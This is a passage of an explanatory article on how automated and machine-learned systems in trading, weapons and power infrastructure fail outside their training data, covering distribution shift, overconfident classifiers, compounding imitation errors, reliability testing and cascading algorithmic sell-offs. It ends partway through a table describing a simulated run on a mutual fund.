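# Automated systems with narrow training data in control of infrastructure, weapons and trading: how they fail and what guards against it

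## What it means to put a narrowly trained system in control

Banks, armed forces and utilities let automated systems make some decisions, such as selling shares, firing on an incoming missile or disconnecting a power line, often faster than a person could. Some of these systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. Others learned their behaviour from data that cover only some of the conditions they can meet in use. When conditions fall outside those the data cover, a system with the power to act can cause damage before anyone corrects it. Machine-learning researchers, safety engineers, financial regulators and military planners all study this problem but use different vocabularies, so the terms need defining first.

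### Trained models and hand-written rules

A hand-written rule system is automation that responds as its programmers specified, however complex the responses. An ordinary thermostat fires the boiler when the room falls below 19 degrees because somebody chose that rule. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. A "learning" thermostat records when the household turns the dial and derives a heating schedule from that record, without anyone writing the schedule by hand. The data can also come from the model's own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act by trial and error. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats reinforcement learning as a main route to learned control.

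*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) distinguishes trained models from conventional software by where their specifications come from. A specification states what a program should do in a given situation, and testers of conventional software compare the program with it. The developers of a trained model instead choose a data set and a training objective, which together imply the specification, so a tester may have no document that states what the model should do in a snowstorm, for example.

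The distinction between trained systems and hand-written rules is not always clear in practice. An expert system combines facts and rules supplied by specialists, and it can reach conclusions its builders never worked out, even though they wrote every rule. Many systems also use both approaches. For example, a trained model might forecast a price, and a hand-written rule might sell when the forecast drops below a threshold. If such a system causes harm, an investigator has to find out which part produced the harmful action. Several famous failures, including the 2010 Flash Crash, involved hand-written rules and no trained model.

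The lessons of those cases about speed, delegated power and automated systems reacting to one another also apply to trained models, because they don't depend on where the behaviour came from. The lessons about the origin of the fault apply less well, because an engineer can read a written rule and spot the missing case, whereas the relationships inside a trained model stay implicit in its data. Kroll and Berzins find hand-written designs easier to check against a specification, but they do not conclude that rules are simply safer. The assumptions about the world in a hand-written design are easy to overlook and can be harder to correct once found, while with a trained model, analysts can at least examine the data and how people gathered them.

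### Data, operating domain and feedback

A model's training distribution is the range of situations in the data it learned from and how often each one appears. For the learning thermostat after its first winter, that means dozens of weekday mornings, fewer weekend mornings and perhaps a single snowstorm. Frequency matters because one snowstorm gives the thermostat little basis for learning how to handle others.

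Narrow training data leave out, or barely include, situations the system will have to act in. A program that learned journey times from term-time traffic, for example, has little or no data on traffic on the first day of the school holidays. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because none of its training data came from such weather. This mismatch is called distribution shift. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an appreciable difference between the data a system meets after deployment and the data used to train and test it.

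An operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system may act. The manual for a robot lawnmower might allow it to run inside its boundary wire, on dry grass, in daylight. Weapons have operating domains too. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons (DoD, 2023), requires reviewers to confirm that certain autonomous weapons will complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within those limits must break it off or get further input from its operator.

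It is easy to confuse a system's operating domain, which is the set of conditions people allow it to run in, with its training distribution, which is the range of conditions its training data cover. The two may not match. If a manual permits winter use but the training data stop in October, an operator can follow the manual and still run the system in conditions it was not trained on.

In a closed loop, a system's actions change the inputs it receives next. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heat and then reads the temperature that the heat has raised. Kroll and Berzins describe a closed loop in the housing market, where buyers look up a website's automated valuation before making an offer, and the website computes its valuations from the prices buyers have paid. An error in the estimate can therefore produce sales that appear to confirm it. Kroll and Berzins add that such a gap between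 a system's model and reality can grow until it closes suddenly, as in a stock market crash.

### Four levels of control authority

Control authority is how far a system may act by itself. It can be divided into four levels, based on what the system does and what happens if the person in charge does nothing.

| Level | What the system does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends an action for a person to carry out | Nothing happens |
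| Act after approval | Carries out an action once a person agrees to it | Nothing happens |
| Act unless vetoed | Starts an action that a person can stop | The action goes ahead |
| Act alone | Acts with nobody in a position to step in | The action goes ahead |

The big change comes when a system no longer needs an operator's approval to act and the operator can only veto its actions. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or slow, the action now goes ahead, where before it would have been blocked.

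In trading, most of the newer AI agents (programs that can work through a task in several steps, using other software as they go) are at the advise level, the bottom of the scale, where an agent might propose a purchase to a dealer. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by two British regulators, describes agents that mostly recommend actions while people decide and execute, at firms that are reluctant to let software execute trades on its own. Older, often hand-written programs that split a large order into small ones and send them to an exchange have long acted alone within preset limits. The newer agents may also begin to act alone. *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems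 that take them.

A gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles acts unless vetoed if it selects and fires on the missiles by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. DoD calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It counts such systems as autonomous weapons, a wider class of weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. That class therefore includes both upper levels.

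A protective relay on a power line acts alone. It measures the current and, when the reading passes a set value, opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, before anyone in the control room can intervene. The relay follows hand-written rules, so a system can have a high level of authority without any learning. Trained models can be given very different levels of authority over infrastructure. The National Academies' 2025 study lists potential uses that include anticipating demand on a power grid, which is advice, and adjusting the direction of traffic lanes, which is action if the model's output controls the lane signals directly.

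One machine can have different levels of authority over different decisions. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person identifies the target and the missile's autonomous functions do the rest. Such a missile needs approval for its target but steers itself. Calling a whole weapon or trading system "autonomous" therefore conveys little unless it is clear which decision the word refers to.

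The "loop" terms are also used inconsistently. CRS matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. Kroll and Berzins use "in the loop" for a person who decides based on a machine's recommendation, which is closer to the advise level. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the 2023 text, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in DoD policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said in July 2026 that people still routinely conflate the official categories. Those categories may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according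 to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Giving an automated system little formal authority does not guarantee that people control it. Kroll and Berzins call it a gross oversimplification to assume that including a person in the chain tightens control, since people may confidently follow a wrong recommendation. They prefer to ask whether the people involved can notice a bad action and stop it in time.

### Why crises leave so little data

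Control matters most in crashes, blackouts and battles, but these events have the least data, partly because they are rare. Suppose a grid operator stores one reading a second for ten years, during which the grid suffers two large blackouts, each with a ten-minute build-up. The archive holds about 315 million readings, but only 1,200 of them, roughly four in a million, come from the build-up to a blackout. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so for learning how blackouts begin, the operator has something closer to two examples than to 1,200.

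The operator also cannot count on a third blackout resembling the first two. After a disaster, exchanges rewrite their trading rules, and utilities replace equipment and retrain staff, so the old records describe a market or a grid that no longer exists in quite that form. Going further back adds more crises to the training data, but they are less relevant. Steier and colleagues encountered this trade-off in cybersecurity, where the data used to detect intrusions and malicious software become outdated. They observe that if data must be recent to be useful, less of it is available for training, which limits performance.

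Opponents deliberately exploit the gaps in a model's training. The National Academies' 2023 study warns that an adversary can attack a model with camouflage, concealment or deception even when its computer defences hold. DoD's list of what can make a weapon fail includes jamming, decoys and false signals, alongside unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An enemy who learns which situations a model handles badly has every reason to create more of them, so situations missing from the training data become more likely in use than peacetime counts would suggest. Markets face a milder form of the same pressure from traders who profit by anticipating a predictable algorithm.

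Control also limits the evidence, because records show only what followed the action taken. When an operator cuts power to some customers in time to prevent a blackout, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Kroll and Berzins describe the same effect in a system that recommends maintenance on a vehicle engine. Technicians follow the recommendations and their work becomes the data for the next version, so a lighter schedule that might have worked as well is never tried. A system that has not yet been given any authority has no data at all on how the world responds to its actions.

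Engineers can fill some of the gaps in historical data by simulating crises and training the system on the results. How much this helps depends on how well they understand what they are simulating. Electricity obeys the same physics in every blackout, so a good grid simulator can produce realistic emergencies that have never occurred, though it may still miss a software fault or a confused operator. Battle simulations are less reliable because the real enemy may act differently from the simulated one. Markets probably fall in between, because the rules of an exchange are easy to reproduce but the behaviour of frightened investors is much harder to simulate.

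### Narrow for which task?

Whether training data are too narrow depends on the task. Kroll and Berzins separate closed-world tasks, where designers can bound the possible answers beforehand, from open-world tasks, where they cannot. Recognising the staff who may enter a building is a closed-world task, while identifying anyone who walks past the camera is an open-world one. The same staff photographs could be enough for the first task but far too narrow for the second. A classifier built to choose among ten kinds of object must fail on an eleventh unless its designers gave it a way to answer "none of these", and even then it is hard to say how reliable that answer will be.

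Even a very large training set can be too narrow for a given job. A language model's training text may well include power engineering textbooks and inquiry reports on past blackouts. But in an emergency, a control room needs second-by-second readings from failing grids, matched with the switching that operators tried and the results, and the text may include almost none of this. Such a model could explain blackouts fluently despite having almost no data on how to stop them.

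Hand-written systems can be similarly narrow, because their designers foresaw only some conditions and tested only some of those. When an unforeseen condition arises, the system may have no rule for it, or may apply a rule written for a different purpose. Kroll and Berzins give the example of standard grammars, rule sets for splitting language into its parts, which have failed on dialects their writers did not have in mind. In their view, every automated system, trained or not, will eventually meet a situation that nobody anticipated in development or testing.

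### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Because serious failures are rare, no single method can establish how dangerous these systems are. Theory can prove that a failure is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold. Experiments, including simulations, can change one condition while holding the rest steady, which makes them the best guide to cause and effect, but they test only conditions that somebody has thought of. Accident investigations show what happened in a real system under real pressure, but they cannot give a failure rate because they start from disasters. Kroll and Berzins also note that many investigations have difficulty separating a fault in the system from an error by its operator. Surveys and operating records show how widely organisations use these systems and how much authority they give them, and good records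 include the uneventful hours that investigations leave out. Survey answers usually come from the firms themselves, and the sample limits the conclusions they can support. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the British regulators' results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that changes in the respondents and questions make it harder to compare the results with earlier years.

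## Why a model fails outside its data and may not notice

Developers usually judge a trained model by counting its mistakes on data they held back from training. That count predicts performance in use only if the situations in use come from the same distribution as the data. The standard assumption is that all cases are independent and identically distributed, which means that one case does not affect the next and that each kind of situation is as common in use as in the data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often make this assumption. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, a paper on controlling uncertain physical systems, expect it to hold only rarely in real applications.

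### Covariate, label and concept shift

A model receives an input x, such as a radar track, for which the correct answer is y, such as "hostile". The training distribution is a joint probability, p(x, y), the frequency of each pair. It equals p(x) · p(y∣x), the frequency of each input times the chance of each answer given that input. It also equals p(y) · p(x∣y), the frequency of each answer times the chance of each input given that answer. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor in that product unchanged.

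| Shift | Trading | Weapons | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate:** p(x) changes, p(y∣x) stays the same | A model that estimates the cost of selling shares learned from calm days and meets a day with ten times the usual volume | A ship-recognition model that learned from daytime images runs at night | A model that forecasts electricity demand learned from mild winters and meets extreme cold |
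| **Label:** p(y) changes, p(x∣y) stays the same | Forced sales become far more common, though each one looks as it always did | Hostile aircraft are half of the training examples but one in a thousand in peacetime | Faults become more common as transformers age, with the same warning signs as before |
| **Concept:** p(y∣x) changes, p(x) stays the same | A central bank stops defending its currency, so a price dip that used to precede a recovery now precedes a fall | The enemy starts using a type of truck that only civilians used to drive | Engineers reroute a pipeline, so a flow reading that used to be normal now means a leak |

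Label shift can make a detector's alarms mostly false even if the detector recognises each kind of object as well as before. Suppose a detector flags 99% of hostile aircraft and 1% of civilian ones. On a test set that is half hostile, 99% of its alarms are correct. In airspace where one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, it raises about ten false alarms for every true one, so only 9% of its alarms are correct.

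Concept shift is especially hard to spot because the inputs look normal, so out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, misses it. The change in the right answers shows up only in the outcomes, which may come too late to prevent damage in a battle or a market crash.

A shift can also start inside the machine. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that wear and vibrate, and a software module that reports a temperature in Celsius to a system that takes Fahrenheit.

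Inputs within a model's operating domain can also be unfamiliar to it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, but even a rare European sign, which is inside it, may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that does appear in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Switching the detector off outside Europe would prevent only the errors on Chinese signs.

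### How an average score hides a weakness

Suppose a camera system that watches for intruders at an electricity substation identifies objects correctly 95% of the time by day and 40% by night. Its developers test it on a set of images of which 5% come from the night:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%

The utility then runs the system around the clock, so that half of its images come from the night:

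0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% = 67.5%

The error rate has more than quadrupled, from 7.75% to 32.5%, though the model did not change. A larger test set with the same mix of cases would only have given a more precise estimate of the 92.25% accuracy.

Separate scores for day and night would have exposed the problem, and the utility could have used them to calculate the average for any mix of day and night images. But 1,000 test images would include only 50 taken at night, so the 40% night score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With no night images, there would be no night score. The night score cannot be worked out from the overall score alone, because a detector that was right 97.1% of the time by day and never at night would also have scored 92.25%.

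### Why confidence can stay high

Many models attach a confidence level to each answer, but unfamiliar inputs often don't produce low confidence. A system set to act alone when confidence is high and call a person when it is low may therefore act alone on inputs unlike its training data.

A typical classifier computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If its only categories are "warship" and "fishing boat", it must divide the 100% between them even when the camera is pointing at an oil rig. Consider a very simple version that uses only a vessel's length in metres, L, and computes the probability of a warship as

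1 / (1 + e^(−(L − 50)/10))

Suppose its training data cover vessels from 20 to 80 metres long. The formula gives 50% for a 50-metre vessel, 95% for an 80-metre one and more than 99.99999% for a 300-metre container ship. The percentage depends on the input's distance from the line dividing the two categories, and an input very unlike the training data can be far from that line. Large neural networks have much more complicated dividing lines, but they commonly convert scores into percentages in a similar way and can give wrong answers high percentages for the same reason.

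Developers can calibrate a model by adjusting its stated confidence until, for example, answers given at 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Calibration has the same weakness as accuracy, because developers check it against data they already have. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues compared models that look for eye disease in retinal photographs. The models' calibration was similar on camera types in the training data but diverged on a camera type absent from that data.

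Low confidence is still worth acting on, and Hodge and colleagues' review includes methods that use it as a sign of unfamiliar input. However, it is a mistake to assume that high confidence means the input is familiar.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues studied a wider problem they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data. These models may behave differently once conditions change, though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

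To demonstrate this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network, ResNet-50, 50 times, changing only the random choices made during training. On the standard test photographs, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a spread of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the spread grew to 2.4 points. Distribution shift explains the lower average, and underspecification explains the wider spread. Accuracy on the standard test gave almost no indication of which models would do better on the pixelated photographs.

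The underlying cause is that the data are not enough to single out one model. D'Amour and colleagues also show this with a textbook model of an epidemic, in which the unknowns are the rate at which an infected person infects others, β, and the average number of days they stay infectious, D. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The two early curves look the same, but the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. Clinical evidence on how long patients stay infectious will settle which is right, but counting early cases more accurately will not.

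An electricity utility that retrains a control model every month could, without knowing it, get a new version that matches the last on ordinary days but responds differently to a failing grid. Hand-written rules don't have this particular problem, because rebuilding a program from the same rules normally gives the same behaviour, right or wrong.

### What a mathematical guarantee has to assume

If we know how far conditions can move from those in testing, we can bound how much worse a model can get. The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution and the distribution in use give to the same set of cases. The model's error rate in use cannot exceed its error rate under the test distribution plus this distance.

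For the substation camera, the share of night images rises from 5% to 50%, so the distance is 45 percentage points. The bound on the error rate is 7.75% + 45% = 52.75%, and the actual rate of 32.5% is within it. But calculating the bound requires the future share of night images, which a developer may not know. If every case in use were of a kind missing from the data, the distance would be 100 points and the bound would allow an error rate of 100%.

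Under total variation, a slightly darker image is no closer to the original than a completely black one. The Wasserstein distance corrects this by measuring how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Bounds based on it usually assume that a small change in the situation can cause only a small change in the loss. This assumption is reasonable for room temperature but less so for a protective relay, where a tiny increase in current can disconnect a line.

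Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan use the Wasserstein distance to guarantee how closely a controlled machine follows its plan. One controller is designed for a known, idealised version of the machine. A second corrects for the difference between that version and the real machine, and they prove that the two machines' distributions of states stay within a set distance of each other. The second controller therefore limits the shift, whereas an ordinary bound only gives the most damage a given shift could do. The method needs a good idealised model, which engineers have for aircraft but not for market panics, and assumptions about what that model leaves out.

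### When the controller causes the shift

Like changes in the environment and faulty equipment, a controller's own mistakes in a closed loop can take it into situations its data do not cover. The clearest analysis of this comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the gap between the model's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps.

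A model might be trained to copy recordings of a trader who never holds many shares. If one mistaken purchase leaves it with more shares than the trader ever held, the recordings contain no example of how to return to a normal holding. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it further from anything in the data.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows where the square comes from. It assumes that the model errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations the expert visited, and that it gets every step after its first error wrong. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), in which case T − t + 1 of the T steps are wrong, counting step t itself. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over every t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε, and the loss cannot exceed T.

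With one error per thousand steps (ε = 0.001), the difference between recovering at once and never recovering is large:

| Number of steps | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

If the model never recovers, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the loss. Testing the model separately on each of the expert's recorded situations would show 99.9% accuracy in every row.

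Growth with the square of T is the worst case, though some problems do reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the total grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are easy to correct. If one mistake adds at most u to the eventual total, and ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, the model's mistakes add at most uTε. With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.3. The value of u is small for a ship that drifts slightly off course, because it can steer back, but may be enormous for a missile fired at the wrong aircraft, because it cannot be recalled.

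Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developers run the partly trained model, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the data and train again. This teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. A utility cannot collect examples this way on a live grid, because a half-trained controller could black out a city. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, raise this objection to most existing remedies, which need either an expert on call or repeated runs in a simulator. They add that copying the expert perfectly would not be enough, because outside disturbances and errors in the model of the machine can also push the machine into unfamiliar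 states.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the system can train on situations its own actions produce. But if it trains in a simulator, the conditions shift when it starts controlling the real system.

### How much failure-free testing proves

The statistics of rare failures are the same for trained models and hand-written rules. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail about once in every 1,000.

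Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate the same rate with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This figure is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

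Failures that happen more often are much easier to test for. The report gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate that rate.

Aviation sets a far harder target of at most one failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that statistical testing of such software would take impractically long. By the 3/n rule, meeting the target requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines running at once.

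Running two separately written programs side by side can make simultaneous failure very rare if their failures are independent. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will then fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli identify this independence as the key assumption behind the method. Two models trained on the same narrow data are unlikely to fail independently, because the same situations were missing from their training.

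Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can calculate reliability figures in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who follow a standard without trying to do so may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. These positions are compatible. An engineer who needs to show that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 uses can run 30,000 realistic, independent tests, but the same method cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

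A more basic limit is that the bound applies only to the conditions the tests sampled. Suppose snow accounts for 0.1% of the 275 million test miles. Those 275,000 snowy miles can rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100,000 miles, a bound a thousand times weaker than the overall result. If the test included no snow, it provides no evidence about snow. The System Safety mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025) warns of the related error of comparing a system's record in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

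The trials must also be independent. A controller that correctly handled both of the blackouts in the grid archive described earlier would have passed only two independent trials, however many readings the archive holds. The 3/n shortcut does not work for such small numbers, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. Two successes therefore do not rule out a controller that fails in three blackouts out of four.

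### Can physics, simulation or more data close the gap?

A model can still extrapolate beyond its training data if it has learned a relationship that stays the same under new conditions. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, make this argument for relationships that physical mechanisms produce.

For example, the heat that a current generates in a power line grows with the square of the current. If a line has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, it produces 16 kilowatts of heat at 400 amps and 25 kilowatts at 500. A model that extends a straight line through those two points predicts 70 kilowatts at 1,000 amps, while a model restricted to the correct physical formula predicts 100 from the same data. But the formula gives the right answer only if the resistance stays constant. A copper conductor that warms by 50 degrees has about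 20% more resistance, which raises the true figure to about 120 kilowatts. Physical knowledge therefore helps only if the designers have included the effects that matter in an emergency.

Two quantities can also move together because a third causes both, a principle Ullrich and colleagues cite from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Two share prices might rise and fall together for years because the same funds own both, then separate when the funds sell one of them. A model that learned only the correlation would be unable to anticipate the separation.

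Simulation can supply huge numbers of emergencies. A developer could run 3 billion simulated hours without a failure and lower the 3/n bound to one failure per billion hours, but that bound would hold only for the simulator. To apply it to the real system, the developer has to assume that the simulator reproduces every condition that could cause a failure, about as often as it really occurs.

When developers know what is missing from the training data, the most direct remedy is to add it. If more night images raised the substation camera's accuracy at night from 40% to 85%, its round-the-clock accuracy would rise from 67.5% to 90%. Where real examples are too dangerous or expensive to collect, developers can generate artificial ones. Hodge and colleagues describe image generators that produce unusual cases for training detectors of unfamiliar inputs. This approach assumes that the generated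 cases resemble those the system will meet, but the generator also learned from existing data and may have the same gaps.

After a concept shift, adding older data can even make matters worse, because they strengthen a prediction that no longer holds.

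## Models and simulations of automated systems reacting to one another

A trading program or a weapon can also face unfamiliar conditions because other automated systems react to what it does. Developers often test a system alone or on recorded data, where nothing responds to its actions, so several systems can each pass such tests and still do damage when they interact.

### How a small fall becomes a large one

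Suppose a share price falls by 1%, and the fall triggers automated sales that push the price down a further g%. That second fall triggers more sales, which push it down by g² %, and so on. If every fall is a percentage of the starting price, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.5, the falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. With g = 0.9, they add up to 10%, although no single fall is larger than the first. The total is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1, so an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 20%.

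At g = 1, every round is as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit. A real price cannot fall below zero, so something outside the formula has to end the cascade. The sellers may run out of shares, new buyers may arrive, or the exchange may halt trading.

This can happen even if no firm's program is faulty. Suppose ten firms run programs that limit losses by selling as the price falls, and each program contributes 0.09 to g. A firm that tests its program alone will see a 1% fall grow to only 1.1%. When all ten programs run at once, g is 0.9 and the same 1% fall grows to 10%.

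Simple hand-written rules can have the same effect. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give two examples from finance: the automated selling that contributed to the crash of October 1987, and the losses of August 2007, when funds with the same strategies sold at the same time.

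With trained models, g is harder to predict because nobody can read it from a written rule, and it may change when a firm retrains its model. Measuring g on calm days could also be misleading, since a panic may drive away the buyers who normally keep it low.

### Shared models and missing crises

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that AI will make financial firms behave more alike. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so most banks and funds will probably use the same ones, with data from the same few suppliers. Their systems will tend to detect the same danger at the same time and sell together, leaving nobody to buy. Danielsson calls this a monoculture. He doubts that freely downloadable models would prevent this, because they were trained on much the same data.

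The argument also depends on the shortage of crisis data, which Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) attribute to financial crises being infrequent and unique. In his slides, Danielsson suggests that a bank pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and cares mainly about survival on the other one. A model trained on ten years of trading would therefore have data from only two or three days when banks were trying to survive. The bank would also come to rely on the model more because of its good record on the other days.

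Regulators that use the same models as the firms could have the same blind spots. Danielsson warns that they might then treat agreement between firms' reports as evidence that the reports are right, when it comes from a shared error.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) puts part of this argument into a mathematical model, in which AI's speed and reliance on common data can make the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt. But in Danielsson's account, AI can also help. If a shock is small enough to absorb, the profitable response is to hold on or even buy, and systems that decide this quickly will steady the market.

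### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are prone to accidents because their parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions are ones that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute something else. When a system has both properties, several minor faults can become a disaster before its operators understand what is happening.

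Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can add to the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

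Critics object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so analysts may call a system complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed. Researchers at Berkeley also pointed to organisations such as US aircraft carriers, which run complex and fast-moving operations with few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for identifying where to look for problems than for predicting how often they will occur.

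Automated markets fit Perrow's description fairly well, since programs respond to one another within fractions of a second. His account also covers accidents that Danielsson's does not, because they can involve parts that have nothing in common, while a monoculture fails because its members are alike.

### Do diverse algorithms dampen shocks?

Defenders of automated trading reply that some programs sell when prices fall, but others buy when prices seem low or earn money by always offering to buy and sell. These other programs add liquidity, which lets investors trade without moving the price much.

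The cascade formula can include such buyers. Suppose that after each 1% fall, automated sales would lower the price by 0.9% and automated purchases would raise it by 1.1%. Then g is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the total fall from a 1% shock is 1/1.2, or about 0.83%, so the algorithms dampen the shock. But if the buyers switch off their programs during a panic, g rises to 0.9 and the same shock becomes a 10% fall. The reply therefore holds as long as the buyers stay in the market, but evidence from calm days cannot show that they will.

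Diversity can also help by cancelling out errors. If 100 programs value a share with independent errors of about £1 each, their average will typically be wrong by only 10p. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the average will typically be wrong by about 51p, and adding programs cannot reduce that below 50p. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises shared errors as an objection to the idea that a well-designed market can produce good prices from naive traders, since programs with similar data or the same underlying model may make the same mistakes.

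Some evidence suggests that language models give similar advice in different circumstances. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a test in which Andrew Lo of MIT and his colleagues asked seven models to assess a stock in 64 scenarios, varying factors such as analysts' opinions and recent price movements. The more capable a model was, the less its valuations varied across the scenarios. But the test measured only advice, and investors who receive the same advice may still trade at different times or in different amounts.

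Diversity among programs is a weaker answer to Perrow's argument. A market with many kinds of program is less likely to have all of them making the same mistake, but it has more combinations of programs that nobody has tested together. Slowing the market down would address tight coupling more directly.

### A simulated run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested whether automated investors would start a run on a mutual fund (*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, European Central Bank bulletin, May 2026). They compared Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, with language models, which reason from a written description. Each investor can redeem a share now for a guaranteed payment or stay for a later payment that depends on how the fund's investments perform. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay, so an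 investor who expects others to redeem has a reason to redeem too.

In the full working paper, *Ex Machina*, the fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 decide whether to redeem and the rest always stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to make that payment. If W investors redeem, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the economy, which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1. An investor therefore faces payments like these:

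| Strength of the economy (θ) | Redeem | Stay, if nobody else redeems | Stay, if all 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
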